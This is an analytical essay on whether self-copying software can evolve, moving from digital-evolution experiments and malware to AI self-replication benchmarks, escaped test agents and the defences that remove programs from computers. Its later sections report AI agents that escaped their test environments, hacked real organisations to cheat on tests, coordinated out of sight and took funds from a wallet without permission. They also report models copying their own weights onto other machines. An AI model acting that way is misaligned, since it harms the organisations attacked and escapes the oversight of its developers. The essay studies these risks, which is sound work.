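If some changes are harmless, a copy does not have to be perfect to be as good as the original. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, included this in the formula for the maximum length. If λ is the share of single changes that are harmless, then for small u

L_max ≈ ln(σ) / (u(1 − λ))

If 36.8% of changes were harmless in the BFF example, the limit would rise from 2,900 bytes to about 4,600. An earlier formula by other researchers had implied that harmless changes could remove the limit. Takeuchi and colleagues showed that this formula overlooked the fact that copies near the threshold often contain several errors, all of which have to be harmless. They tested their own formula by simulating the evolution of a 76-nucleotide RNA molecule. The formula predicted a threshold error rate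 of 5% per nucleotide, and the simulations gave between 4.5% and 4.8%. The share of harmless changes also rose during the simulations, from about 31% to 40%, so selection had made the molecules more tolerant of mutation.

Harmless changes also let a population reach improvements that need more than one step. Suppose a useful new function needs two particular changes, each with a chance of one in a million per copy. If the first change is fatal on its own, both must occur in the same copy, which has a chance of one in 10^12. If the first change is harmless, copies with it can multiply for many generations until one of them acquires the second.

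Schulte and colleagues found signs that real code can vary in ways selection can build on. They started with a sorting program of 175 lines of compiled code and added harmless changes one at a time, until they had versions 250 changes away from the original that all still passed the tests. The later versions tolerated further changes better than the original had.

In another experiment, the researchers put five bugs into each of 11 programs and produced 5,000 harmlessly altered versions of each program without using information about the bugs. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one version happened to avoid the problem. Most of these repairs were in a different part of the program from the bug. A change that made no difference under the old tests could therefore become useful under new conditions, which is how harmless variation can contribute to evolution.

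In living things, development can also turn a small change into a large one that works. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the genes that regulate eye development in fruit flies, and fairly complete eye-like structures grew on the wings. When a limb develops, other tissues adapt to the bones, so a change in the skeleton does not require separate mutations in those tissues. Conventional software rarely adjusts itself like this. If a mutation added a new field to a database, for example, the rest of the program would normally ignore it.

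### Weights, prompts and agent instructions

A small change to a machine instruction can make a computer do something completely different. In a neural network, a small change to one weight usually changes the result only slightly, because each output depends on a sum of many weighted inputs. Developers rely on this tolerance when they round a model's weights to make it smaller, often with little loss of performance.

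Networks can tolerate a change to every weight at once. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), agents with small networks of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights evolved useful behaviour even though the simulation added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.03, to every weight of each offspring. The exact weights did not have to survive copying, so the simple error threshold does not apply to such a network.

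This tolerance does not extend to every copying error. In the 16-bit format these agents used, flipping one particular bit would turn a weight of 0.03 into about 10^37. It is also unclear how well the result applies to large language models, which have billions of weights. Noise that a small network tolerates might ruin a much larger one.

Training changes weights in a more directed way, but it can undo earlier gains. Erden points out that a network learning a new task can lose the weight patterns it needed for old ones. Developers can reduce this loss by including examples of the old tasks, but a lineage that trained itself without them might lose one ability as it gained another.

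Prompts and an agent's written instructions also tolerate changes better, because a language model can usually understand a misspelled instruction or one with its sentences in a different order, although losing the word "not" could still reverse its meaning. A language model can also change the instructions for a reason. If an agent keeps failing because it forgets to save its work, a model can add a line telling it to save, which random mutation would almost never produce. The same ability lets an agent add code that already works.

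Rewriting can have a high error rate. Suppose a model rewrites a whole prompt for each new agent and spoils or drops each instruction one time in twenty. With σ = 2, the same formula gives a limit of about 14 instructions. An agent could avoid these errors by copying the prompt exactly and then changing only one line. This is an advantage over living things, which cannot choose when to copy their genes exactly and when to change them.

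But purposeful changes don't necessarily help survival. In the market experiment by Pilgrim's team, the model tended to make prompts longer when it rewrote them, even in populations without selection. Language models therefore solve the shortage of variation, but they bias that variation towards changes they treat as improvements.

### How complex digital organisms have become

The best known example of a complex function evolving in software comes from Avida. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues reported in *Nature* on 50 populations of up to 3,600 digital organisms each. Every population began with a hand-written program that could copy itself but not perform any logical operations. Programs received extra processor time for performing these operations. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and shows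 where they agree, made a program 32 times faster. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers knew of needed 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU and none of the simpler operations, it evolved in none of 50. Selection could therefore build a complex function from random changes, but only because simpler functions were rewarded along the way. In one lineage that the team traced, EQU depended on an earlier mutation that was harmful when it first appeared.

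The same was true in the soups of Cicala and colleagues, where solutions to easier formulas served as starting points for solving harder ones. An isolated population given only one hard formula consistently failed to solve it, even when the team rewarded small improvements.

In another experiment, the team reduced a program's chance of interacting if it took many steps to pass its test. Programs of only 32 bytes evolved to distinguish the test from an interaction with another program, and to run less code during the test. This supports Müller and colleagues' concern that a system's behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere, although these programs did not intend to deceive anyone.

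Comparing numbers and evaluating formulas are still far simpler than thinking. Evolution in such systems also tends to stop producing new kinds of things, as Taylor found in his review and Rasmussen's team saw in Coreworld.

One likely reason is that the designers fix in advance what programs can gain. Once an Avida program performs every operation on the list, learning another brings no reward. Cicala's programs could never be longer than 32 bytes, which left little room for new functions. In nature, organisms keep creating new opportunities for one another. Trees gave birds a place to nest and beetles wood to eat.

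Digital systems may also lack a good way to combine useful parts from different lineages. Knierim and colleagues think living things benefit greatly from exchanging genes, but they do not consider the interactions between programs in BFF a good model of this exchange. They write that finding one "remains an open problem".

Small scale may also be part of the explanation. Cicala's soup had 524,288 programs and ran for a million epochs, which gives about 5 × 10^11 chances for a program to change or interact. A single person with a viral infection can contain twice that many viral genomes at once. But a larger population would not help if everything useful that could evolve in its world had already done so.

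### Evolving behaviour without rewards

Bejjani and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, tested how much scale matters. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an account of the work that Harvard's Kempner Institute published in March, describes it as a deliberate departure from ordinary machine learning. The agents had no goal or reward, and their networks changed only by mutation. Agents that gathered enough food and water could reproduce, and those that didn't died.

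The agents lived on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, in populations that reached more than 60,000. They had to collect water, energy and a material called biomass, which they also needed to make offspring. They could move, eat, rest, reproduce and, in some experiments, attack one another. Runs lasted two million steps unless the population died out first. The largest run took about ten hours on a single graphics processor.

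In one set of experiments, the world consisted of sea and a beach. Agents that wandered onto land often failed to find their way back and died, so biomass built up on land and became scarce in the sea. In one run, the agents had no sensor to show which way they were facing, and the whole population died out after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with that sensor, some agents began to travel inland for biomass and return to the water after about 150,000 steps. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach of biomass, and the population survived to the end of the run.

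Agents with a compass evolved these journeys in all four runs at each of the three largest world sizes, but less reliably in smaller worlds. Even in the largest world, agents without a compass evolved them in only one of four runs. According to John, larger populations recovered better from early accidents and harmful mutations.

The shape of the land also mattered. On an island, agents with a compass evolved the journeys in all four runs, but around a lake they did so in two and died out in the other two. Bejjani and colleagues suggest this is because walking straight east or west on the island always leads back to water, while no such simple rule works around the lake. The agents may therefore have evolved something closer to a useful habit than to an understanding of the landscape.

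In other experiments, agents that could see a seven-by-seven patch of squares around them moved less and ate more than agents without vision, and their populations were larger and more stable. They attacked less often, but about 75% of their attacks killed another agent. Agents without vision sometimes had high kill rates too, possibly because they gathered in dense clusters, so vision may not explain the whole difference.

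These results show that selection can shape neural networks into useful behaviour without anyone scoring them. However, the designers provided the sensors, the rules of the world and a single action that produced a complete offspring. The agents also had no memory, so they could not learn from experience or plan a route and remember it. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, hopes that larger worlds will produce behaviour like that of an octopus or a bird, but he says it is not yet known what that would take.

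## What self-copying software has done outside the laboratory

Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves on ordinary machines for about four decades, usually against the owners' wishes and without any of the help that the Harvard team gave its simulated agents. A worm travels between machines as a separate program, while a virus adds its code to other files and spreads with them. If programs evolve easily in real computers, malware (software written to do harm) is the obvious place to look for that evolution.

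### Why malware changed through its authors

Malware has changed a great deal since the 1980s, but people made nearly all the changes. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) report more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone. As far as they knew, human engineers had produced every one.

The programs met two of the conditions for natural selection, because they copied themselves and defenders removed some kinds more thoroughly than others. But the programs lacked inherited variation in behaviour. Many viruses changed how their code was written from copy to copy without changing what it did, which Iliopoulos and colleagues call cryptic variation. Every copy still spread in the same way and did the same damage, so a defence that recognised this behaviour would stop them all.

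Their next claim, that there can be no differences in fitness without variation in function, is too strong. Many scanners recognised viruses by their appearance, so a copy that looked different could outlast its relatives, as one of their own examples shows. But such changes don't build on one another, so even after a thousand of them, a virus can still do only what its author wrote it to do.

The paper attributes the failure to brittle code rather than lack of time. One population of *E. coli* needed about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and the paper estimates that a computer virus could go through that many in weeks. It suggests that evolution works best when between 10% and 40% of changes are harmless, and reports that programs for ordinary PC processors tolerate changes to only a fraction of a percent of their code.

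This seems to conflict with a later finding by Schulte's team that 36.8% of changes to ordinary software were harmless, but those changes involved whole pieces of valid code, unlike most copying errors. Ordinary programs can therefore tolerate some changes, but accidental changes are rare and seldom of that kind.

Malware authors had neither problem. They could rewrite half a program in an afternoon, test it against the latest scanners and borrow ideas from rivals. A population of programs that improved only through lucky copying errors could hardly have kept up.

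The surroundings still influenced which kinds of malware became common. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware to the way one community of species replaces another, as when shrubs and then trees take over an abandoned field. Changes in computing, competition between kinds of malware and the response of antivirus companies all drove the succession. The comparison is helpful but limited, because when a defence wiped out one kind, its replacement came from malware writers who had noticed what failed, not from descendants that had adapted.

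This makes malware hard to classify as either breeding or an ecosystem. People supplied the variants, as breeders do, but once a worm was released, its author had little control over which copies survived. Even then, the worm's evolution depended on people changing its code.

### Copies that changed by accident

A few strains of malware did change without anyone rewriting them. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a copy of CIH, a Windows 95 virus, in which random damage changed code that the virus didn't need for copying itself. The damaged copy could still spread, and most scanners no longer recognised it. In the other main case, a fault in Microsoft Word produced thousands of variants by corrupting macro viruses, which are made of the small scripts that people attach to documents. Many variants still worked because the program that ran the scripts often skipped the damaged lines.

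These changes were real mutations, because they arose by chance and the copies inherited them. In the case of CIH, the change also helped its carriers survive, which is enough for one step of natural selection. Complex adaptation takes many steps, each building on the last, and neither case shows a second step. The changes also removed or scrambled something, and none gave a virus a new ability.

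In May 2017 the worm WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. Before attacking, it checked whether a certain web address was active, and stopped if it was. Two researchers registered the address on the day the outbreak began, and this "kill switch" largely ended it.

Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* examines the versions of WannaCry that were still spreading at the end of 2018. Over three months, the security company Sophos had blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' machines. The attempts involved 12,481 different files, but only 40 attempts used the original WannaCry file. Mackenzie's team obtained 2,725 of the files, and all had a way around the kill switch and a broken encryption component.

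| | Attempts Sophos blocked, October to December 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| Original file | 40 |
| Most common altered file | about 1.5 million |
| Three most common altered files | 2.6 million |
| All files | 5.1 million |

The changes to WannaCry's kill switch looked like manual edits to the finished program, and Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* attributes them to one or more people who modified the worm after the attack. The most common altered file already existed two days after the outbreak and contained both changes. The paper doesn't explain where the thousands of rare files came from, and some may be damaged copies.

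Nobody directed what happened next. The altered worm could spread where the original stopped, and because it encrypted nothing, owners had no reason to notice it. WannaCry also skips machines that already have it, so a computer with the harmless version could not be infected by the harmful one. The two versions were therefore competing for the same machines, and inherited differences determined which spread more. By the definition used here, that is natural selection among variants that people had made.

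The table overstates how completely the altered worm replaced the original. Sophos counted attacks, and the original makes few because it stops when it finds the web address. One of the researchers who registered the address said it had prevented about 60 million activations in June 2019 alone, so the original was still on many machines. The altered worm also didn't go on to acquire anything new. The three most common files had the same broken part and differed only in how they got past the kill switch.

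Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that malware able to evolve might mostly become harmless, as they say often happens in biology. WannaCry is one case where the harmless form did better than the harmful one, though clumsy editing may have broken its encryption.

### Viruses that infected worms

*Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) describes a different kind of accident, in which a virus infects a worm and the worm then carries it to the next machine. This can happen when both are on the same computer, because many viruses add their code to any program file they find, and a worm is a program file. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found 40,000 such hybrids in a sample of 10 million infected files, or 0.4%. One combined Rimecud, a worm that stole passwords, with Virtob, a virus that took orders from a remote attacker.

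Bitdefender's press release *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) reports that every virus-worm hybrid the company had analysed was an accident. It estimates that there were 260,000 hybrids in the world, assuming the sample was typical of all 65 million known pieces of malware. It also says that hybrids had become more common in recent years, but concedes that no older data existed. Bitdefender sells antivirus software, so it had a reason to make the threat sound large. The news report *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) notes that the researchers seemed to have no evidence that a hybrid did more damage than its two parts would separately on the same machine.

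A more basic limitation for the question of evolution is that the count doesn't show whether the hybrids copied themselves. The 40,000 files Bitdefender counted could come from 40,000 separate accidents or from a handful of hybrids that kept copying themselves. Telling these apart would require finding the same worm and virus, joined in exactly the same way, on many machines over a long period. Neither of Bitdefender's accounts follows a hybrid from one copy to the next. It is quite possible that some hybrids spread for years, but there is no evidence that any founded a lasting lineage.

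Even in a hybrid that lasted, the worm and the virus would be only loosely joined. Whenever the worm spread with the virus attached, the two reproduced as one unit, as a transition in individuality requires. But the virus could also spread through any other file it infected, and worms without the virus kept spreading on their own, so the two didn't depend on each other the way an animal's cells do.

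Antivirus programs may have added some variation. Botezatu describes a hypothetical case in which an antivirus program removes a virus from an infected worm and leaves the worm working but slightly altered, so that a scanner no longer recognises it. Iliopoulos's team also mention that disinfected worms can escape attention.

Macro viruses mixed more thoroughly. When two of them infected the same document, their scripts could mix with each other and with any harmless scripts already there. Iliopoulos's team compares this to coinfection, in which two biological viruses in one cell produce offspring with parts of both. Most of this mixing only put existing functions side by side, and the paper gives no example of a mixture that could do something neither parent could.

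### Thomas Ray's reserve for digital organisms

Malware was never meant to evolve, but Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, wanted to see what would happen if someone deliberately released digital organisms onto a worldwide network and protected them. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked for thousands of volunteers to run Tierra in the background on their computers, where the organisms would run on spare processor time.

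Ray hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago when most of the main groups of animals appeared. In the original Tierra, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly could beat anything more complicated. A network would offer more varied conditions. Processor time would be plentiful on machines whose owners were asleep, so an organism might benefit from sensing conditions elsewhere and moving, perhaps travelling round the planet each day to stay where it was night. Once complex organisms had evolved, people could capture useful ones, breed them and neuter them for sale.

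The reserve would have limited where its organisms could run and spread. Tierra's organisms consisted of instructions for a simulated computer, so on any real machine they were harmless data. They could travel only between machines whose owners had installed the program. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the design.

Ray held three trials between November 1996 and January 1997, each lasting a few days, with about 140 machines in all. He started each trial with an organism that had separate code for copying itself and for comparing conditions on other machines. In every trial, the organisms first stopped comparing machines and moved more or less at random, then lost the comparison code altogether. Selection had again favored quick, simple copying, although Ray had designed the environment to reward more than that.

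*Evolution of Complexity*, by Ray, reported that in later runs the sensing part split into two specialised parts, raising the organism's number of cell types from two to three. Ray saw this as a first sign of the increase in complexity he was looking for. He also wrote that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments", and that no evolving program had contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information.

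The public reserve does not seem to have opened. The *Network Tierra FAQ* describes a working system still in testing and "not ready for distribution yet". In 2002 Russell Standish wrote in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that the Tierra team were still hoping for a version whose organisms would keep growing more complex. Ray had expected hosts to switch the program off within days, weeks or months if it gave them nothing in return. The organisms could not prevent this or make themselves worth keeping.

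### Spore.fun

Thirty years after Ray's proposal, AI agents could earn money, and a team led by Marvin Tong at Phala Network tried to use those earnings to drive evolution. Their project, Spore.fun, began on 25 December 2024. Each agent was a program built around a language model, with its own cryptocurrency wallet and account on the social network X. It ran on hardware designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. Soon after its creation, an agent issued a digital token that anyone could buy, and promoted it on X. The proceeds were meant to pay for the agent's computing time.

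Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project for four months and interviewed two of its developers. An agent produced offspring if the total value of its tokens reached $500,000. It was programmed to destroy itself if it didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days. Each child received its parent's settings, such as how often to post and how to word its prompts, with some random changes.

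The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six agents, four agents and one agent. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants had stopped running, while the original was still running with about $114,000 in its wallet.

On paper this was a complete evolutionary loop, but the selection had little to do with the agents. A developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that buyers rushed to Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they went on sale, before either agent had had time to show what it could do. Adam and Eve also had identical code, so their early success cannot have come from inherited differences between them. On Godfrey-Smith's scales, success in this population depends very little on an individual's own features. Selection of that kind produces drift, and thirteen offspring are too few to produce much beyond drift.

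Automated traders were the worst threat. They watched the wallets that paid for new agents, bought up the first tokens at once and left the new agents without funds. One early generation died out this way. The next launches used a new method, which annoyed ordinary buyers, and the generation after that used a better one. Hu and Rong describe this as an arms race between predators and prey. However, the developers wrote the defences as patches, so people did the adapting, as with malware.

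After Adam and Eve had spent about two weeks gaining separate experience, a developer proposed letting the community add features to their offspring. Adam rejected the idea in a post and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong call this a form of cultural speciation. But a language model can easily give two different answers to the same question, and with only two agents there is no way to tell whether experience or chance caused the disagreement. It was Tong who then wrote down separate rules for the two lines of descent.

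The agents' independence had other limits. The developers kept a switch that could shut down any of them. The agents also needed an audience to earn income, and X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. Spore.fun shows that software can cover its own costs for a while when people find it entertaining. The agents' descendants died when such tokens went out of fashion. Ray had roughly the same fear about volunteers getting bored.

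### Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

Spore.fun's agents reproduced by calling a routine that their developers had written. Other researchers have tested whether AI models can do the copying themselves. *RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on another computer, acquiring money or computing power, and continuing to run outside human control. The institute gave RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks to seven models in isolated test environments.

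The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest form of 9 of them. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt would be enough for a score of 50%. The models did well at buying computing time and badly at keeping copies running. All of them failed the kind of identity check that banks use for customers. UK AISI did not test the whole process, and it does not claim that a model that passed every part could complete it.

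Palisade Research, an American research group, did test the whole process, and published the results in May 2026.

| Model that did the copying | What it copied | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | A Qwen model | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (Alibaba) | Itself | 6% to 19% |

The highest rate for a model that copied itself was 33%, by Qwen3.6-27B. The 81% reported in headlines comes from tests in which researchers told Claude and GPT to install one of Alibaba's public models instead of copying themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their models' weights, as Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B also completed a chain of copies across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.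 The researchers stopped the chain after three stages, with the last copy still working.

The researchers told the models to replicate and had planted security flaws in the target computers. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Others thought that the size of modern models would limit their spread, because moving more than a hundred gigabytes across a monitored network attracts attention. That argument applies better to the largest models than to Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one high-end graphics processor. Live Science also reports that a year earlier the success rate was 6% for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's, so the 2026 figures will probably soon be out of date.

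The tests provide evidence about only one part of evolution, reproduction. Each machine in the chain received the same weights and instructions, so there was nothing for selection to act on. The tests also don't measure how many working copies each copy makes before someone removes it. If that average stays below one, the lineage dies out, however skilful its members are.

### Agents that left their test environments

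In July 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a closed environment. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the agents got onto the internet, worked out that the test answers were probably on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its systems to cheat. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI models.

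Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the test involved about 700 agents and that the attack lasted from 8 to 13 July. The agents had also turned an internal software store into a message board, where they coordinated their work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) instead reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

In an early Reuters report carried by Calcalist, a source said that none of the agents in the other incidents were believed to have left OpenAI's own network. By late September, however, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation and closer control of access to model weights.

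Other companies then found incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had hacked real organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake. BTPM reports that one model broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another uploaded malware to a public library of Python code, and the malware stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it. Google and Meta also traced incidents to test environments mistakenly connected to the internet.

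These accounts describe break-ins, theft and coordination, but none describes a model setting up copies of itself on outside computers. An agent that escapes and leaves no copy has no descendants, so its behavior cannot become more common through reproduction. The incidents do show that several abilities an escaped lineage would need already exist together, and that agents may use them without being asked.

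The OpenAI agents' cheating also bears on the dispute about breeding. The agents cheated to get a better score. If no one had noticed, they would have looked like more capable models, and a developer who chose which models to keep by test results would have favoured them. A trait can spread this way without any agent copying itself.

### Text that spreads through chatbots

The 70,000 messages suggest that text, which is much smaller than a model, could also replicate. If one agent posts a trick and others repeat it, the text multiplies even though the number of agents stays the same. The journalists' accounts do not trace individual messages, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

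Spore.fun is a small example of text getting into an agent and out again. Its agents stored the replies they received on X and drew on them when writing new posts. Pranksters discovered that if they repeated an insult often enough, an agent would repeat it too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on the risks of advanced models, uses the term "mis-evolution" for agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory. Such a change happens within one agent's lifetime, and becomes part of an evolving lineage only if other agents take up the altered text and pass it on.

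In a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez described a case that also involved people. Some users found that during long conversations their chatbot, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, took on a persona with a name and a mystical manner, and often talked about spirals and awakening. Some of these users published the persona's writings online, including "seeds", which are prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

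A seed gets copied when a person pastes it into a chatbot, the chatbot writes new texts in the same spirit, and the person posts them. Copying requires both a model and a user. The copies vary a lot because no two conversations are alike and users edit what they post. Some seeds surely attract more users than others. People choose what to share, but they don't have to intend for any particular line of seeds to outlast others, so the selection could be largely natural.

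Inheritance is much less certain, because it requires a persona to resemble its parent more than it resembles other personas. The first personas arose without a seed, so the model must already have had a tendency to produce them. Two personas may therefore be alike because the same model produced both, even if neither was copied from the other.

One could separate the two explanations by tracking an arbitrary detail, such as an invented name in a seed that has nothing to do with spirals or awakening. If the name turns up in the seeds that the resulting persona writes, and in those of the next persona, the text is being passed on. If the name disappears within a round or two but the spirals still come back, the likeness comes from the model. In that case the seed would trigger traits the model already has instead of passing them on, and the persona would vanish once the company changed the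 model that produces it.

Calling a persona "parasitic" also implies that it spreads at its host's expense. People who lose sleep, money or friends to a persona are harmed, but people who enjoy the conversations and post a few of them may not be. A text could evolve in either case, because its fitness depends on whether people keep passing it on.

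## What removes self-sustaining programs from real computers

In the soups, only mutation and neighboring programs removed a program. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that every processor in the world has an owner who wants it for their own purposes. A program that nobody wants must therefore take computing time from people who will try to get it back. They can do this in several ways, each of which lowers a self-copying program's fitness differently.

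### Barriers to copying

BFF's replicators, including the palindrome that took over a soup, reproduced by writing over the program next to them. An ordinary computer prevents this. Each running program has its own set of memory addresses, and the operating system controls which parts of the physical memory they refer to. Unless the operating system makes an exception, a program has no address for another program's memory and cannot overwrite it. If it tries an address outside its own set, the processor reports an error and the operating system normally stops the program. Most processors can also mark stretches of memory as data and block anything stored there from running.

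A program can make the operating system start another copy of it. A fork bomb, which can be a single line of code, does this repeatedly and can freeze a computer in seconds, but restarting the computer removes all the copies. To survive a restart, a program has to store itself on the disk and get the computer to run it again. Access rights, the rules about who may read, change or run which files, make this harder. A program started by an ordinary user can usually change that user's documents but not the operating system or other people's files, so it has fewer places to store copies. Access rights offer much less protection against an AI agent whose owner has given it the password to a cloud account.

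Code signing limits variation more than copying. The developer uses a secret key to make a signature from the program's contents, and the computer checks it with a matching public key before running the program. If even one bit has changed, the check fails. A computer that enforced this for all code would run only exact copies of signed programs, so selection would have no mutants to act on.

iPhones come close to this, but most PCs and servers are less strict, and signatures rarely cover what a program reads as data. A signed interpreter will run any script, and a signed chatbot app will follow a prompt that someone changed a minute ago. Signatures are therefore least likely to protect the parts of an AI agent that vary most easily.

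### Limits on how long a copy runs

Companies with many servers usually replace a server rather than repair it when they update their software or suspect a fault. The replacement is a fresh copy of a master disk, called an image, so anything that got onto the old server disappears. The lining of the human gut similarly sheds its surface cells every few days, along with any microbes attached to them.

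How much replacing servers lowers a program's fitness depends on timing. Suppose a program needs ten days on average to get a copy onto another machine. If the operator replaces each server after a week, each copy leaves 0.7 copies on average and the lineage shrinks. If the operator waits twenty days, each copy leaves two and the lineage grows. Replacement therefore favours programs that copy themselves quickly. It favours programs that get into the server image even more, because the operator then installs them on every new server. Replacement also leaves in place whatever the company stores elsewhere, such as in a database or an agent's memory files.

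Metered computing removes programs that nobody will pay for. In the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, an average agent would at first have run out of money in about five rounds. At the last round's costs, it would have lasted about 17 rounds, but the population still spent more than it earned. The population kept its size only because every replacement arrived with fresh money.

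Computing charges remove a program only if they lead someone to switch it off, which can take time. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large servers in May 2026 for a job that one server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Its operator had set no spending limit and owed $6,531 after 24 hours.

An agent might also pay with money that isn't its own. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a research model that needed tokens to test a cryptocurrency app. When it failed to get free ones, it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but an agent that did the same with real money could stay online at someone else's expense.

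### Scanners, patches and users

Scanners remove copies already on a machine, while patches fix flaws in installed software that new copies could use to infect it. A patched machine stays protected after the outbreak ends, like a person who has become immune to a disease.

*On the Evolution of Malware Species* (Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou, 2012) draws its evidence from the WildList, a regular list of malware found spreading among ordinary users. Most malware never spread widely enough to get onto the list. Between 1993 and 2010, the ten largest families' share of entries rose from 38% to 77%. The paper concludes that malware on the list "either mutates and evolves rapidly, or eventually diminishes and vanishes". This is evidence of strong selection against programs that stay the same, but not of programs adapting by themselves, since people wrote nearly all the new versions. The WildList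 did not record how many machines each program had infected, so it cannot be used to estimate how fast defenders removed malware.

Users remove software for more ordinary reasons. They delete a program because it is slow or annoying, or they buy a new computer and never reinstall the program. A program that nobody reinstalls will lose most of its copies within several years, even if no one objects to it.

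### What would continue without people

These pressures differ in how much human effort they need.

| Pressure | What applies it | If people stopped attending to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated memory | Processor and operating system | Would continue while the machine had power |
| Access rights | Operating system, using settings people chose | Would continue, including any mistakes in the settings |
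| Signed code | Operating system, using keys people manage | Would continue, but nobody could cancel a stolen key |
| Clean images | Staff or scheduled software | Might continue, with images that grew out of date |
| Metering | Billing software | Would continue while payments worked |
| Scanning | Scanners, using updates from security companies | Would miss more and more new programs |
| Patching | Developers and owners | Would stop once nobody wrote new patches |
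| Deletion | Users | Would stop |

Keeping programs' memory separate takes the least human attention, but every successful worm has spread despite it. The pressures that adapt to new threats depend on people.

People also keep the machines powered and repaired, so a self-sustaining lineage would do best on computers that people kept running but otherwise forgot about.

### Competition with software that people copy

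A self-copying program might survive by being useful, but it would then compete with designed software that does the same job. Suppose a self-copying program and a designed one both translate documents, and the self-copying one uses 10% of its processor time to find other machines and copy itself to them. It needs about 11% more computing than the designed program for the same work. The designed program uses no processor time for copying itself because its users download it. Its developers can also fix a mistake in every copy at once, while the self-copying program improves only when its lineage happens to acquire an improvement.

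Crops have changed in a similar way. Wild wheat scatters its own seeds, while domesticated wheat keeps them until harvest and spreads poorly by itself. It still covers more than 200 million hectares because farmers sow it. In the soups that Cicala's team ran, programs also did better at hard problems when they did not have to copy themselves.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a simulated network of servers that copy themselves and pay their own rent. Storing a terabyte on it cost €241 a month, about ten times the commercial rate. Most of the difference comes from renting servers at retail prices, and the commercial rate leaves out bandwidth and management, so the figures do not measure the cost of copying. Dogariu and Pouwelse accept that their network cannot compete on price and think its customers would be people whose material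 other services refuse to host.

The competitive argument is therefore weakest where nobody will supply a designed alternative. It also does not apply to a program that steals computing time, because the machine's owner pays for whatever time the program wastes.

The computer scientist Edward Lee argues in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM) that populations of programs evolve together with the people who use them. Successful software earns its developers income, which pays for more copies and new versions, and existing languages and tools influence what programmers write next. Lee quotes a remark that the sea fashions Breton fishing boats, because a badly made boat sinks and nobody copies it. Users similarly shape software by abandoning what doesn't serve them, and Lee concludes that software that doesn't benefit people "likely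 fails to propagate".

This describes commercial software well, but a program only has to benefit the people who decide whether to copy it. Advertisers may pay for an app that its users would be better off without. Lee's argument also doesn't require the software to be self-sustaining, since people still do the copying.

### A model of removal and escape

Biologists who study new diseases can calculate how likely a lineage is to escape removal. A virus that passes from animals to people may infect a few of them and die out unless it first adapts to human hosts. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) models this process using the average number of people each case infects. The equivalent for software is R, the average number of copies that one copy makes before something removes it.

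If R is below 1, the lineage dies out. The original makes R copies on average, those copies make R² between them, and so on. The average number of further copies is

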